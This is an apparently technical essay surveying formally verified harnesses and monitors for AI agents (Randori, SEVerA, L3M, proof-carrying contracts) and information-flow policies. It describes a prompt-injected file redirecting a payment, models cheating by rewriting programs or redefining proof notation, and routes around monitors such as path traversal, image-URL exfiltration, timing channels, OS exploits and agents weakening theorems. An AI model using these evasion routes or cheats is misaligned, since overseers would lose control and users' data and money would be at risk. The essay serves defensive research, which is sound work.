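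Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without checks, and roughly twice as many as CaMeL with checks. But sixteen tasks are too few for precise comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for Randori's 75% completion rate with GPT-5.2 runs from about 56% to 94%. Randori also had an advantage in the comparison with CaMeL's checks, because its tools have looser policies and its programs are allowed to endorse untrusted data. Removing endorsement lowered its completion rate by 10 to 12 percentage points when there was no attack.

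The low attack rate is also less impressive than it looks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack requires a tool or file that the agent's program would never use, so writing the program in advance is usually enough to stop it. Only the other 47 really test the flow limits. Even a perfect record on those shows, with 95% confidence, only that an agent resists at least about 92% of such attacks.

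### How two attacks got through

Both successful attacks were on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. GPT-5.2 wrote a program that endorsed the details in the file, so the payment tool treated the attacker's account as a trusted recipient and sent the money.

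The attack is consistent with the theorems, because it redirected money without revealing a secret, and the second theorem protects only secrecy once a program uses endorsement. The integrity guarantee holds only for programs that endorse nothing. Garby and colleagues confirm that the attack fails when they remove endorsement, but removing it also makes three of the sixteen tasks impossible, since they require the agent to act on a file's contents. A proposed ban on endorsing twice would not have stopped the attack, because the program endorsed the account number only once. The other proposed restriction, a fixed list of permitted values, would also block genuine bills from new suppliers.

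Endorsement therefore limits how far the guarantee holds for any model. Secrecy doesn't depend on the model, but integrity does, because in Randori the model that writes the program also decides what to endorse. A new model might endorse more freely than the old one. This attack never succeeded against the other two models, but no theorem ruled that out. Requiring the user to approve every endorsement would remove the model from the trusted base, but the agent would have to interrupt the user more often.

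### Contracts that survive retraining

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents whose models change by design. A planner model writes a program that calls other models, and the system then trains those models to do the task better. Any guarantee based on how they behaved before training would be unreliable afterwards.

SEVerA puts a guard around every model call. Each guard has a contract, a condition that links the call's output to its input. If the model's answer satisfies the contract, the guard returns it. If not, the guard calls the model again with a report of which parts of the contract failed, up to five calls in all. If every answer fails, the guard runs a fallback, an ordinary program that Dafny has already proved to satisfy the contract.

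Whatever the model does, the guard returns either an answer that passed the check or the fallback's output. Let θ be the model's parameters, Gθ the guarded model, Φ the condition on valid inputs and Ψ the contract. Then

for all θ and x: if Φ(x), then Ψ(x, Gθ(x)).

Dafny verifies the rest of the agent's program using only these contracts, so the result also holds for all values of θ. SEVerA can then train the models purely for performance, because no change to their parameters can make the agent violate the specification.

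In one test task, an agent adds annotations to a Dafny program so that Dafny can verify it. Models sometimes cheat by changing the program into one that is easier to verify. The contract therefore requires the output to be a valid program that differs from the input only in its annotations. The fallback returns the input unchanged, which is rarely helpful but always satisfies the contract. A guard on the office assistant's email tool could similarly fall back to sending nothing.

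The table compares SEVerA with the best of the existing methods that Banerjee and colleagues tested. The tasks include turning maths problems into formulas and handling customer-service requests under company rules, as well as two sets of Dafny programs.

| Task | Success, best existing method | Success, SEVerA | Rule violations, best existing method | How often SEVerA used a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
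| Dafny programs (HumanEvalDafny) | 86.9% | 97.0% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Dafny programs (DafnyBench) | 81.6% | 89.1% | 8.2% | 7.9% |
| Maths formulas | 44.7% | 66.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Retail customer service | 42.2% | 53.6% | 0% | 15.6% |
| Airline customer service | 39.4% | 52.6% | 0% | 21.6% |

SEVerA broke no rules on any of these tasks, while the small model Qwen3-8B, working alone, broke the company's rules in 76.3% of retail conversations and 68.4% of airline ones. The fallbacks explain little of SEVerA's success. On their own, they completed 29.3% of tasks on DafnyBench, where some programs need no further annotations, and at most 5.4% elsewhere.

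Only the maths task in the table involved training the models. Training raised SEVerA's success rate there from 53.2% to 66.0%, and there were still no violations, as the theorem predicts. SEVerA also used training in a separate set of tasks, finding formulas that fit noisy data. It found a program it could verify for 33 of the 35 problems. Two existing methods always returned a formula, but their formulas broke the rules on 31% to 63% of the problems.

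A SEVerA contract checks one input and one output at a time, so it cannot express noninterference. A contract could require that an email goes only to approved recipients, but not that its wording does not depend on the salaries. The guard could also leak information if the choice between an answer and a fallback depended on a secret.

### What the proofs take on trust

None of the three proofs has to trust the model for the properties it guarantees, but each relies on other things.

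| System | What a machine has checked | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Containment verification | Every step of a description of the harness obeys the policy | The policy, the link between formal events and real effects, the code that turns the model's text into actions, Dafny and its compiler |
| LLMbda | Every program satisfies noninterference, and the interpreter runs programs as the theory describes | The labels on data sources, the tools' policies, the connections to the model and to real tools, Lean |
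| SEVerA | The agent's program meets its specification for all model parameters | The specification, the library functions and the facts assumed about them, Dafny and its translation into Python |

Policies can contain mistakes that no proof will reveal. In Randori, the tool for immediate payments requires a trusted recipient, but the tool for scheduled payments requires only a trusted amount. An attacker who controls the recipient of a scheduled payment can therefore redirect the money without breaking any rule. Garby and colleagues describe the policies as a simplification for a proof of concept. The theorems hold for these policies as well as for stricter ones.

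Assumed facts can be wrong too. SEVerA treats its library functions as black boxes and relies on axioms about them, which Dafny accepts without proof. One axiom from Banerjee and colleagues is that, for any x up to 1, raising x to a larger exponent never gives a larger result. This is true for x between 0 and 1 but false for x = −2, since (−2)² = 4 is larger than (−2)¹ = −2. The error probably does no harm in their example, where the specification covers only non-negative x, but a false axiom can let a verifier accept a faulty program.

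The events in a proof must also match what the computer actually does. Moon and Varshney prove that every recorded file path starts with the path of the agent's workspace. If the workspace is /work and the check only compares text, the path /work/../payroll passes, but the operating system reads ".." as "go up one folder" and opens /payroll. A shortcut in the workspace to a file elsewhere would cause the same problem. The harness therefore has to work out which file a path leads to before it applies the rule. Tether's developers found gaps of this kind by having an AI agent attack their system, which is a sensible complement to a proof.

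The guarantee about real effects also requires what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which means that everything the agent can do to the outside world must pass through the verified interface. If the office assistant's harness also loads images from the web when it displays a message, an attacker could put payroll figures in an image's address, and loading the image would send them outside the company without any email event. The theorem about the state machine would still be true, but it would no longer describe everything the assistant does.

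LLMbda has a similar gap between its tools and real ones. Its tests represent the bank account as data inside the program, and each tool returns an updated copy. If the interpreter halts a run, that run has no result, so in the theorem an outsider sees only that it did not finish. A real bank would already have made any payments that came before the halt. Those payments could reveal more than the theorem allows for, especially if the stopping point depended on a secret. Garby and colleagues list the treatment of outside data and tools as a limitation.

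None of the three proofs covers timing either. If the payroll figures affect which of 60 possible minutes the assistant sends an email in, the delay alone can carry almost six bits. SEVerA's guards affect timing because every rejected answer requires another call to the model. On the maths task, training cut the average time from 12.8 to 11.7 seconds by reducing the number of retries. Sending emails only at fixed times would hide many such delays, if the work always finished before the next sending time.

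The proofs also assume that the operating system and hardware work correctly. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let someone with limited access to a machine gain much greater privileges. It went unnoticed for nearly ten years before it was disclosed in April 2026. An agent that exploited such a flaw could bypass its harness. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running a verified harness inside a sandbox, which restricts what the whole process can do and limits the damage if an agent gets around the harness. The harness enforces rules about particular actions that a sandbox may be too coarse to express.

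How easily an agent could reach such a flaw depends on which actions it can take. The three rules proved for PocketFlow limit the agent to reading files in one folder and calling approved tools. If one of those tools runs any command the model writes, a single approved call can have almost any effect on the machine. The proof is still valid, but it guarantees little more than that the agent used an approved tool.

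## Does the guarantee survive when agents write their own code and tools?

Code that an agent writes can act without going through the harness, which a new model can't do because it only makes requests. Suppose the office assistant writes a script that converts the payroll into euros, using an exchange rate from a website. If the script can open a network connection, it can leak salaries by including them in the web address it requests, without sending an email for the monitor to check. Proofs that hold for any model don't cover this case, because they assume that there is no such route around the harness.

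In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) drew on 683 papers to survey agents that update their own memory, tools, workflows or weights. They found that problems can start with harmless material when an agent gives it more authority, for example by turning a note into a standing rule or a one-off script into a permanent tool. They argue for checking safety when an agent adopts an update and again when it uses the result.

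Some systems already test such updates. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts, tools and improvement procedure. A kernel that the agent cannot write to accepts a change only if performance on two sets of tasks falls by no more than a small margin and the cost rises by no more than half. But tests can miss serious faults. In one run where an agent also wrote the scoring program for a research problem, the program gave worse results higher scores, and none of the system's checks caught the error. Good performance on a set of tasks also cannot show that a new tool will never send payroll data to an outsider.

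A proof that the guarantee survives needs something that stays fixed while the agents' code changes. This could be the authority the code may use, a small program that checks proofs, or the program that carries out every effect.

### More code, no more authority

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that keeps an agent's authority fixed while its code grows. A person writes a grant, which lists the folders, network hosts and other resources the agent may use. When the agent starts, the harness creates a capability token for each kind of authority in the grant. Every operation that touches files, the network or other programs takes a token as an argument, and the token carries limits, such as a list of permitted hosts. L3M is written in Lean, and only one module of its code can create tokens of a given type. Code that tries to make a network request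 without a network token therefore will not compile.

In L3M, the assistant's currency script would be a sealed program, a single expression in Lean. Its type lists the kinds of effect it may have, so a person can see its permissions without reading the code. The harness makes three checks before it offers the program to the agent as a tool:

- The source has a permitted form and uses only approved building blocks. The harness checks the form first, because processing Lean source can itself run code, and rejecting the program afterwards would be too late.
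- The program uses only the effects that its type lists.
- The agent already holds tokens for all those effects.

The script cannot fetch the exchange rate if the grant includes no network access. If the grant lists one exchange-rate site, the script can contact only that site.

A sealed program can also start child agents. Because this could be a way to gain authority, the harness refuses any request for a child's grant that goes beyond the parent's. A parent also lends each child part of its budget of model calls. For example, a parent with 100 calls that lends 30 to one child and 20 to another has 50 left.

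L3M's main theorems cover these checks separately.

| Subject | What Lean has checked | What the theorem leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Files | No file tool can name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders | Shortcuts to other folders, which separate code checks at run time |
| Authority | A child's grant never exceeds its parent's when the child starts, and no agent can extend its own grant | Grants that a person adds later |
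| Tokens | The harness creates a token only for authority in the grant | Whether anyone can forge a token, which checks on the code prevent without a proof |
| Budget | One round of loans never increases the total that a family of agents can spend | Later loans and repayments |
| Agent-written programs | An accepted program directly names only approved building blocks | Lean's processing of the source, and the code that carries out effects |
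| Review | Under the default settings, a tool always goes to review if its effects have no undo and no token limits them | Whether the reviewer decides well |
| Undo | The harness can restore a file after a recorded edit | Whether the storage system Git returns the bytes it saved, which the theorem assumes |

The theorem about files rules out paths such as /work/../payroll. The theorem about authority needed a correction because a descendant can have more authority than the original agent's written grant. Lean has verified a counterexample. Each agent automatically controls its own branches of the shared storage and can pass that control to its children, although its written grant doesn't mention these branches. The corrected theorem includes them in the limit on descendants' authority.

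The most important gap here is in the theorem about agent-written programs. Eisenach and colleagues say that nothing proves that malicious Lean source cannot affect the machine while the harness loads it. They also argue only informally that the separate checks together protect the whole system. The claim that an agent's capability can grow without its authority growing is therefore a design principle with several proved parts.

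Limited authority also does not guarantee secrecy. An agent that is allowed to read the payroll and contact an exchange-rate site can hide salaries in its requests to that site. Eisenach and colleagues outline a remedy that L3M does not yet include. For each kind of secret, the harness would count the bytes an agent reads and the bytes it sends afterward. The agent could leak no more than the smaller total. For example, an agent that reads 64 secret bytes and then sends two 50-byte messages could leak at most 64 bytes, however it encoded them.

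In the meantime, developers can split the work between two agents so that the one reading the payroll has no network access and the one using the network cannot read the payroll. If the first sends the second a single message of exactly k bytes, at most 8k bits about the payroll can get out, however many websites the second agent visits. The bound fails if the timing of the message, or a file that both agents can see, also carries information. For the currency script, the second agent could post the exchange rate every morning so that the first never needs to ask for it.

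L3M comes closest to a proved flow limit when agents build software in other languages. It uses containers to isolate each step. Lean has checked that once a step in the plan has access to private files, neither that step nor any later one has network access. The protection depends on the container software following the plan.

The evaluation used 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line work. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task.

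| Agent | Tasks solved in at least one attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with a shell and review, unresolved cases approved | 40.5% |
| L3M with a shell and review, unresolved cases rejected | 43.2% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written programs | 24.3% |

A shell lets an agent run arbitrary commands. Removing it leaves only tools whose effects can be undone by the harness or are limited by a token. Without the shell, L3M still solved about two thirds as many tasks as it did with it. Agent-written programs added one solved task out of 37, which is too small a gain to tell whether they help. Review by a second model made no clear difference to success but required about 85% more model calls.

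L3M with a shell trailed Claude Code by 18 percentage points. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap to prompts and a harness they have not yet tuned. Claude Code's shell could also reach the network, and L3M's cannot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of limiting authority on performance. The tasks included no attacks, so the evidence for L3M's security comes from its theorems and design.

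### Code that arrives with a proof

Another approach, which Necula introduced in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), lets the code change but requires a new proof each time. The recipient of a program publishes a safety policy and uses it, together with the program, to work out a statement that must be true for the program to be safe. The supplier sends a proof of that statement, and a small checker verifies the proof before the program runs. The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier, because an attacker who changes the program needs a valid proof for the changed version. Finding a proof can be difficult, but checking it is usually much easier, and the same checker works for every program.

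*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this idea to an agent's individual actions. The agent runs in a sandbox and can affect the outside world only through an agreed set of tools. It must submit a proof with every tool call, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before carrying out the call. The agent can rewrite its own code inside the sandbox any number of times, but the contract, the checker and the tool descriptions stay fixed.

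In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The family cannot inspect the agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission.

The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove for each call. Let s be a state of everything the contract covers, such as spending, bookings and disclosures, and let C(s) mean that this state satisfies the contract. The agent sees only part of the state, its view v. The tool's description D(i, s, s′) says that a call with input i, starting from state s, may pass through state s′. While the contract is active, the agent must prove that

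for every s with View(s) = v and C(s): D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds for every such s′.

Suppose the agent has committed €900 and wants to book a room for €500. According to the tool's description, committed spending may stay at €900 or rise to €1,400, including fees. Both amounts are within the budget, so that part of the proof is simple arithmetic. A €1,200 room could bring the total to €2,100, which is over budget, so a sound checker would reject any proof. The condition covers every state that matches the view because the agent may not know which one it is in. It also requires at least one possible s′, since otherwise a call that the description doesn't cover would pass automatically.

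The Airlock has to form this statement itself. If the agent supplied the statement, it could redefine the notation so that a difficult claim meant "true", then submit a valid proof of it. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have exploited a Lean submission system this way.

In the example session, the agent first tries to book the agency's partner hotel, which has no rating, and the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. Asking again returns the same recorded answer. It then books another hotel, rated 8, for €900. Later, an injected email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address. The agent tries, but the Airlock rejects the call. The agent can collect its fee only by proving that it has booked all three nights and that the visa has come through. Once it has proved both, the family cannot withhold payment.

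A fixed rule could also protect the budget, for example by capping each night at €600. But that cap would reject a €900 night followed by two at €500, even though the three nights cost only €1,900 in total. Under a proof-carrying contract, the agent can choose any sequence of bookings as long as it can prove that each step stays within the budget.

The main theorem covers every agent and every sequence of requests and proofs. The contract holds when work starts, and every accepted call preserves it, even while running. Between calls, the Airlock runs a routine that waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract, and this routine must also preserve it. The contract therefore holds throughout, by induction, as for other invariants. The proof does not depend on how the agent thinks, but it assumes that the checker is sound, that the tools' descriptions cover everything the tools can do, and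 that the Airlock's records match the world.

The guarantee also requires isolation, meaning that the agent can act only through the Airlock. Suppose the agent has the family's card details and pays for a hotel without using the Airlock. If the Airlock's records don't change, they no longer match the real spending. If they do change and show a broken budget, the tools' descriptions must have left out that possibility. Adding it would not help, because if the agent could overspend at any moment, no call would provably keep to the budget.

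The agent must therefore have no access to the Airlock's files, memory or passwords, and no network connection except possibly to the company that runs its model. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that under these conditions the agent adds no effects beyond those the tools could have had without it. This is a form of noninterference, used here to keep the agent's private computation from affecting the tools while they run. An outside company that runs the model receives whatever the agent sends it, so the contract has to allow for this.

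Adding a new tool takes more work than changing the agent's private code, because someone must describe the tool's effects and show that the description is complete. Old proofs can be reused, but the addition may give old tools new consequences. Suppose a travel service adds a list of rooms that hotels are holding for its customers. The old booking tool never changes this list, but if a hotel cancels a room while the tool is running, the list becomes wrong. A cancellation would not make the list wrong if it recorded only that a hotel once confirmed the room.

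Like SEVerA's contracts, these contracts cannot express noninterference, so a clause can require that the passport has gone only to the consulate, but not that the choice of hotel reveals nothing about the passport. The travel example avoids this leak because the agent never sees the passport's contents.

The theory has been checked in Lean, but Ciliberto and colleagues leave open whether agents can find the proofs they need quickly enough for real work. If they can't, the contract still holds, but the trip may never happen.

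### Checking what the code does

Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, doubt that proofs about whole programs will work when AI regularly regenerates the code. Each new version needs a new proof, and a proof is useless if the machine behaves differently from its description or runs a different version. They instead let the generated code propose effects but never perform them. A fixed program, the mediator, checks each proposal against a specification and carries it out only if it matches.

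Their example is a device driver, the software that turns an operating system's requests into commands for hardware such as a disk. An AI system writes a new driver for each computer, and an attacker may have tampered with it. The operating system asks the driver to write data to disk blocks 100 to 107, but the driver proposes writing it to blocks starting at 200, which would overwrite whatever is there. The proposal is a valid disk command and uses the correct data, so a permission check alone would allow it. The mediator compares the proposal with the original request, finds that the starting blocks differ, and rejects the proposal before the disk receives anything.

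Before making a proposal, the driver must ask the mediator for a current view of the relevant state, which comes with a token that works for only one proposal. If the state changes before the driver makes its proposal, the token becomes invalid and the driver has to plan again. The single-use token also prevents the driver from using one request to write twice.

The method needs six conditions. Hu and colleagues show how each can hold for disk commands, and what goes wrong when one fails.

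| Condition | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Each effect shows which operation it belongs to | The same low-level disk write could be part of creating, deleting or renaming a folder |
| The mediator can see all the information it needs | It sees a disk write but not which user asked for it |
| The mediator can group and order effects correctly | Several operations write to the same area at once |
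| Every effect passes through the mediator | A device changes the computer's memory directly |
| The specification lists every possible result | The device returns a result that nobody anticipated |
| The code explicitly asks for storage that survives a crash | Data reaches the device but disappears when the power fails |

The first three conditions depend on the level at which the mediator works. An operating-system request to create a folder has a clear meaning, but the disk writes that carry it out may not. A similar problem arises when Tether interprets coding agents' system calls.

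If the conditions hold and the mediator and specification are correct, every sequence of effects that reaches the outside world follows the specification, whatever code produced it. The guarantee does not ensure that the driver does any work, and it does not cover leaks through timing. The driver may also be free to choose which of several queue slots to use, and that choice can leak secret information if someone outside can see it. A mediator meant to protect secrets would have to make such choices itself or hide them.

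For AI agents, the harder problem is probably the specification. A disk request fixes the location, length and source of the data, so the mediator can check them exactly. But "Summarise the payroll" does not define one correct summary. A mediator could check that the summary goes to the finance director, but would need another method to judge the content.

Hu and colleagues wrote a position paper with no implementation, formal proof or measurements. Their objection to proofs is strongest against Necula's original method, which checks a program before it runs. Proof-carrying contracts check each action, so a new version of the agent needs no proof of its own. The mediator and the Airlock are both fixed programs that control every effect, but the mediator must determine whether an action is right, while the Airlock only has to check the agent's proof. The Airlock can therefore enforce conditions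 that no general procedure could decide, but only if the agent can find the proofs.

### What if the checker itself changes?

A company might eventually want to let an agent replace the checker, perhaps with one that also finds proofs. The old checker could approve the replacement if it received a proof that every program the new one accepts is safe. But if both checkers use the same logic, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 obstructs such a proof.

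Let T be the logic, Safe(x) the statement that program x is safe, and □φ the statement that T can prove φ. The new checker accepts x when it has a proof in T that x is safe. To trust all its decisions in advance, the old checker needs a proof in T that

for every program x: if □Safe(x), then Safe(x).

This says only that whatever T proves safe really is safe, which sounds harmless. But Löb's theorem says that, for any logic of the usual kind that includes basic arithmetic,

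if T proves that □φ implies φ, then T proves φ.

If φ is Safe(x), then T can prove every program safe, including one that emails the payroll to a stranger. A logic that proves only true statements therefore cannot contain the proof the old checker needs.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem for an agent that acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal. If the agent builds a successor that follows the same rule, it knows that the successor will act only on proofs, but it cannot conclude in general that those actions will serve the goal. An agent with a stronger logic, such as a logic T plus the assumption that T's proofs are reliable, can approve a successor that uses T. That successor can approve only one with a still weaker logic, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

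An agent can rarely avoid the problem by checking all its successor's actions in advance. Fallenstein and Soares point out in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) that an agent able to predict every action of a smarter successor would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms, and Löb's theorem applies to that reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed several partial solutions and thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs.

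A fixed checker of one stated property avoids the obstacle because it requires a proof about each action the successor proposes and does not depend on the successor's reasoning. If the successor proposes sending an email, the checker requires a proof that this email is safe, but not that everything the successor will ever conclude is true. The guards in SEVerA similarly check a retrained model's answers without assuming that its reasoning is sound.

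People still have to trust the logic, T. When the checker accepts a proof, it does not prove that T is reliable, because the people who installed the checker have already assumed so. Ciliberto and colleagues list this assumption first among those behind their theorem. People can still make the assumption, but by Löb's theorem T cannot justify it in general.

Some replacements are also possible without solving the general problem. If an agent writes a faster checker for the same logic, T may be able to prove that the new checker accepts a proof only if the old one would, because this claim is about how two programs behave, not about whether T's conclusions are true. The company could also accept a proof only when both checkers do, in which case only one of them has to be sound.

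The proof assistant Rocq has a checker that its developers wrote and verified in Rocq. The verification assumes, among other things, that every computation in the underlying logic eventually finishes. That assumption implies that the logic is free of contradictions, and by a theorem of Gödel's, a consistent logic of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

A sound proof checker can't stop someone who is allowed to edit a theorem from weakening it. L3M's source code can sit in a folder where an agent is allowed to work. If the agent makes a change that breaks a theorem, the program won't build, but it will build if the agent also weakens the theorem to match. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent improving the system hold the specification and the tests, and check every new version against them, including any assumptions added to its proofs.

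## What happens to the guarantee when the policy itself changes?

On Tuesday the company lets the office assistant share a project's budget file with an outside contractor. The assistant reads the file and saves a summary in its memory. That night the contract ends and the company withdraws the permission. On Wednesday the contractor emails the assistant to ask for the summary. The model, the harness and the monitor have not changed, so every proof about them still applies. But those proofs show only that data never goes to anyone the policy excludes, and the policy has changed since the assistant read the file.

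The monitor could apply the rule that was in force when the file was read. The summary's label then lists everyone who could read the file on Tuesday, including the contractor, so the summary goes out. Or the monitor could apply the rule in force when the summary is sent. The label then records which file the summary came from, and the monitor looks up who may read that file now. The choice also matters when a permission widens. Suppose a second contractor joins the project on Thursday and asks for the same summary.

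| Rule the monitor applies | First contractor, after leaving | Second contractor, after joining |
|---|---|---|
| At reading time | Gets the summary | Refused |
| At sending time | Refused | Gets the summary |
| Both must allow it | Refused | Refused |

Checking permissions at sending time is probably the better default, because people who withdraw a permission usually expect it to take effect at once. But it also gives the newcomer access to everything the assistant wrote about the file before they arrived, which the company may not have intended. Requiring both rules to agree avoids this by withholding all older notes from every new member of the project, which is another form of label creep.

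If labels hold fixed lists of readers, the company can apply the new rule only by finding and relabelling every stored copy. *Managing Policy Updates in Security-Typed Languages* (Swamy, Hicks and colleagues, 2006) presents RX, a programming language designed for this problem. In RX, a label names a role, such as "project staff", instead of listing readers. The company can then change who may read the data by changing who belongs to the role, without changing the labels in memory.

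Deleting the summary instead would take it away from the finance director, who is still allowed to read it. The system would also have to delete anything the assistant derived from the summary. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes an agent memory in which forgetting a record also removes every record derived from it. This works if the system tracks which records came from which. In the ordinary agent loop, anything the model writes after reading the file may draw on it, so a strict deletion would destroy much of Tuesday's other work. Deletion also can't remove an email that the contractor has already received.

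### Why noninterference does not settle the question

Ordinary noninterference applies one fixed policy to a whole run. Under Wednesday's policy, an email that the assistant properly sent to the contractor on Tuesday counts as a leak. Under Tuesday's policy, the assistant may keep sending the contractor budget figures until the run ends.

Hicks, Tse and colleagues, in *Dynamic Updating of Information-Flow Policies*, describe a case where no single policy works. A company fires an employee who could read a file and hires another who now needs it. The old policy forbids the new employee from reading the file, and the new policy forbids the fired employee from reading it. A run in which both employees read the file therefore violates both policies, although nobody did anything wrong.

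Their solution is noninterference between updates, which requires each stretch of the run between two policy changes to satisfy noninterference under that stretch's policy. Each change discards the history of how data got their labels. Existing proofs carry over easily because the policy is fixed within each stretch. But discarding that history can hide a leak that takes one step before a change and another after it. Hicks and colleagues expected that a better property would be needed, one that discards some of the history but still accounts for flows across a change.

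Later definitions ask what an observer learns at each moment. Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015), in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, put many of them into one general form. Let X(t) be the set of possible secrets that the observer can rule out after seeing the outputs t. When the next output e arrives, the requirement is that

X(t followed by e) − X(t) ⊆ R,

where R is the set of possibilities that the policy in force at that moment lets the observer rule out. The minus sign removes whatever the observer could rule out already, so only new knowledge counts.

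Suppose the contractor knows that the budget is $100,000, $200,000, $300,000 or $400,000, and the actual figure is $200,000. On Tuesday the assistant tells the contractor that the budget is below $250,000, which rules out the two larger figures and is allowed by the policy. On Wednesday R is empty, so the policy doesn't allow the contractor to rule out anything more. Replying that the budget is above $150,000 would break the policy, because it would rule out $100,000. The definition still allows the assistant to repeat Tuesday's message, since that rules out nothing new.

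Broberg and colleagues consider this a more natural account of secrecy than comparing two runs, because secrecy is about what someone can deduce from the one run they see. Comparing two runs is still a useful step in a proof.

### May someone relearn what they once knew?

Whether the assistant should repeat Tuesday's message is less obvious than the formula suggests. Broberg and colleagues identify four such questions, which they call facets. Designers of security definitions often answer them without noticing, and a small change in a definition can reverse an answer.

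| Question | A case for yes | A case for no |
|---|---|---|
| May a release happen again after the permission ends? | An intelligence agency has released a file to the military for good | A magazine subscriber may not download an old issue after the subscription ends |
| Does permission count as release, even if nobody sent anything? | An app can read the data in memory whenever the policy allows it | A screen had permission to show a salary but never did |
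| May data pass through an intermediary if each step was allowed at the time? | Text from a user goes through two cleaning steps on its way to a database | A patient's records reach a doctor who joined the clinic after the patient left |
| Is one permission enough, even if the result reveals something another rule protects? | Publishing a key reveals a message already released in encrypted form | A report on two salaries reveals one that its owner has withdrawn |

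Of the nine definitions that Broberg and colleagues survey, four accept repeated release, four reject it, and one leaves the question open. A definition that accepts it usually assumes an observer who remembers everything. Askarov and Chong also consider observers who forget, and who can therefore learn something from a repeated message. But requiring security against every forgetful observer is too strict, because some are what Broberg and colleagues call "wilfully stupid".

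Refusing to repeat the message seems sensible for the office assistant. The contractor may have lost the email, or may use an AI agent whose memory has since been wiped, and the company gains nothing by sending another copy.

Whether permission alone counts as release depends on how the contractor had access. If the contractor could get the file only through the assistant and never asked for it on Tuesday, the contractor has not seen it, and the monitor should refuse requests for it on Wednesday. If the file sat in a shared folder all day, the company should assume the contractor copied it.

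Revoking permission to use a value does not always stop readers from learning it later. Suppose Bob and Carla both let a report use their salaries, and it gives their average as $60,000. Carla then withdraws her permission. With Bob's permission, the report then adds that he earns $55,000, so every reader can work out that Carla earns $65,000. All nine definitions treat a policy as a list of permitted flows, so Bob's permission is enough to allow this disclosure. To protect Carla, the monitor would have to keep a record of the average and treat Bob's salary as revealing hers.

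### Locks that open and close

Broberg and Sands designed flow locks, a way to write such policies, and later extended them as Paralocks. A label lists who may see the data and which locks must be open at the time. The label {contractor: engaged, agreement signed} lets the contractor see the data only while both locks are open. The company opens the "engaged" lock on Tuesday morning and closes it that night. The summary in memory has the same label as the file, so the monitor blocks the agent from sending it to the contractor on Wednesday, and nobody has to find the summary or edit its label.

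Data combined from several sources keeps the conditions of all of them. If another file is labelled {contractor: audit finished}, the contractor can read a note that draws on both files only when all three locks are open. A label can therefore describe what is allowed now and what will be allowed later.

The security definition for Paralocks accepts a repeat of Tuesday's email because the contractor learns nothing new from it, but the original definition for flow locks rejects it. A monitor that only checks the lock before sending would refuse the repeat in either case, so it can be stricter than the property it is meant to guarantee.

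With locks, the guarantee depends on who controls them. If the assistant could open the "engaged" lock after reading an email that claimed the contract had been renewed, a stranger could get the lock opened by sending that email. Paragon, a Java-like language based on Paralocks, protects locks with further locks that govern who may open them. Broberg and colleagues call rules of this kind a meta-policy, and they separate it from the set of flow rules that can ever apply and from the function that picks the rules in force. For the assistant, the rules in force might depend on a contract database that the meta-policy lets only the legal department edit.

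### When one operation spans a change

The patient in the table comes from Swamy and colleagues. A program handles a patient's symptoms as follows.

| Step | What happens | Why the policy allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program copies the symptoms into the clinic's records | The clinic's staff are among the patient's doctors |
| 2 | The patient leaves the clinic | The patient decides who counts as a doctor |
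| 3 | Dr Phil joins the clinic's staff | The clinic decides who is on its staff |
| 4 | The program copies the clinic's records into Dr Phil's | Dr Phil is on the staff |

Dr Phil now has the symptoms, although neither the first policy nor the last lets him see them. He could get them because the copy took the clinic's label in step 1, and by step 4 nothing linked it to the patient. The program still satisfies noninterference between updates, since each stretch between policy changes is secure on its own.

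RX prevents this with transactions, which databases use to make a group of changes succeed or fail together. The programmer marks a block of code and lists the policy facts it relies on, in this case that clinic staff may see the patient's data. The system logs every change the block makes to memory. If a policy update contradicts one of the listed facts, the system keeps the update and restores memory to its state before the block. When the patient leaves, the symptoms disappear from the clinic's records, so Dr Phil doesn't find them. Undoing changes can itself reveal a secret, so RX checks for such leaks before the program runs.

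The protection depends on the programmer using a transaction. Broberg and colleagues point out that RX's security definition does not rule out the leak, so a program without the transaction still counts as secure. Transactions also only partly suit agents. A harness can undo a change to a file but not an email, so it would have to hold outgoing messages until the transaction ends, much as Tether holds network requests until its monitor has checked them. An agent may also keep a summary for months, far longer than anyone would leave a transaction open. For stored data, a label that keeps its link to the original source is more practical.

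Hicks and colleagues take the opposite approach and delay the policy change. In their example, a database program checks once that a user belongs to a division, then answers queries in a loop. If the company fires the user while the loop is running, the user keeps access. If it moves the user to another division as a manager, the user can read management reports about the old division, which neither policy allows. Their system marks each piece of running code with the permissions it relies on and postpones any change that would remove one of them. If an agent's task runs for days, a revocation could be delayed for days too. A monitor avoids this delay if it checks the current policy before every tool call and blocks policy changes between the check and the call.

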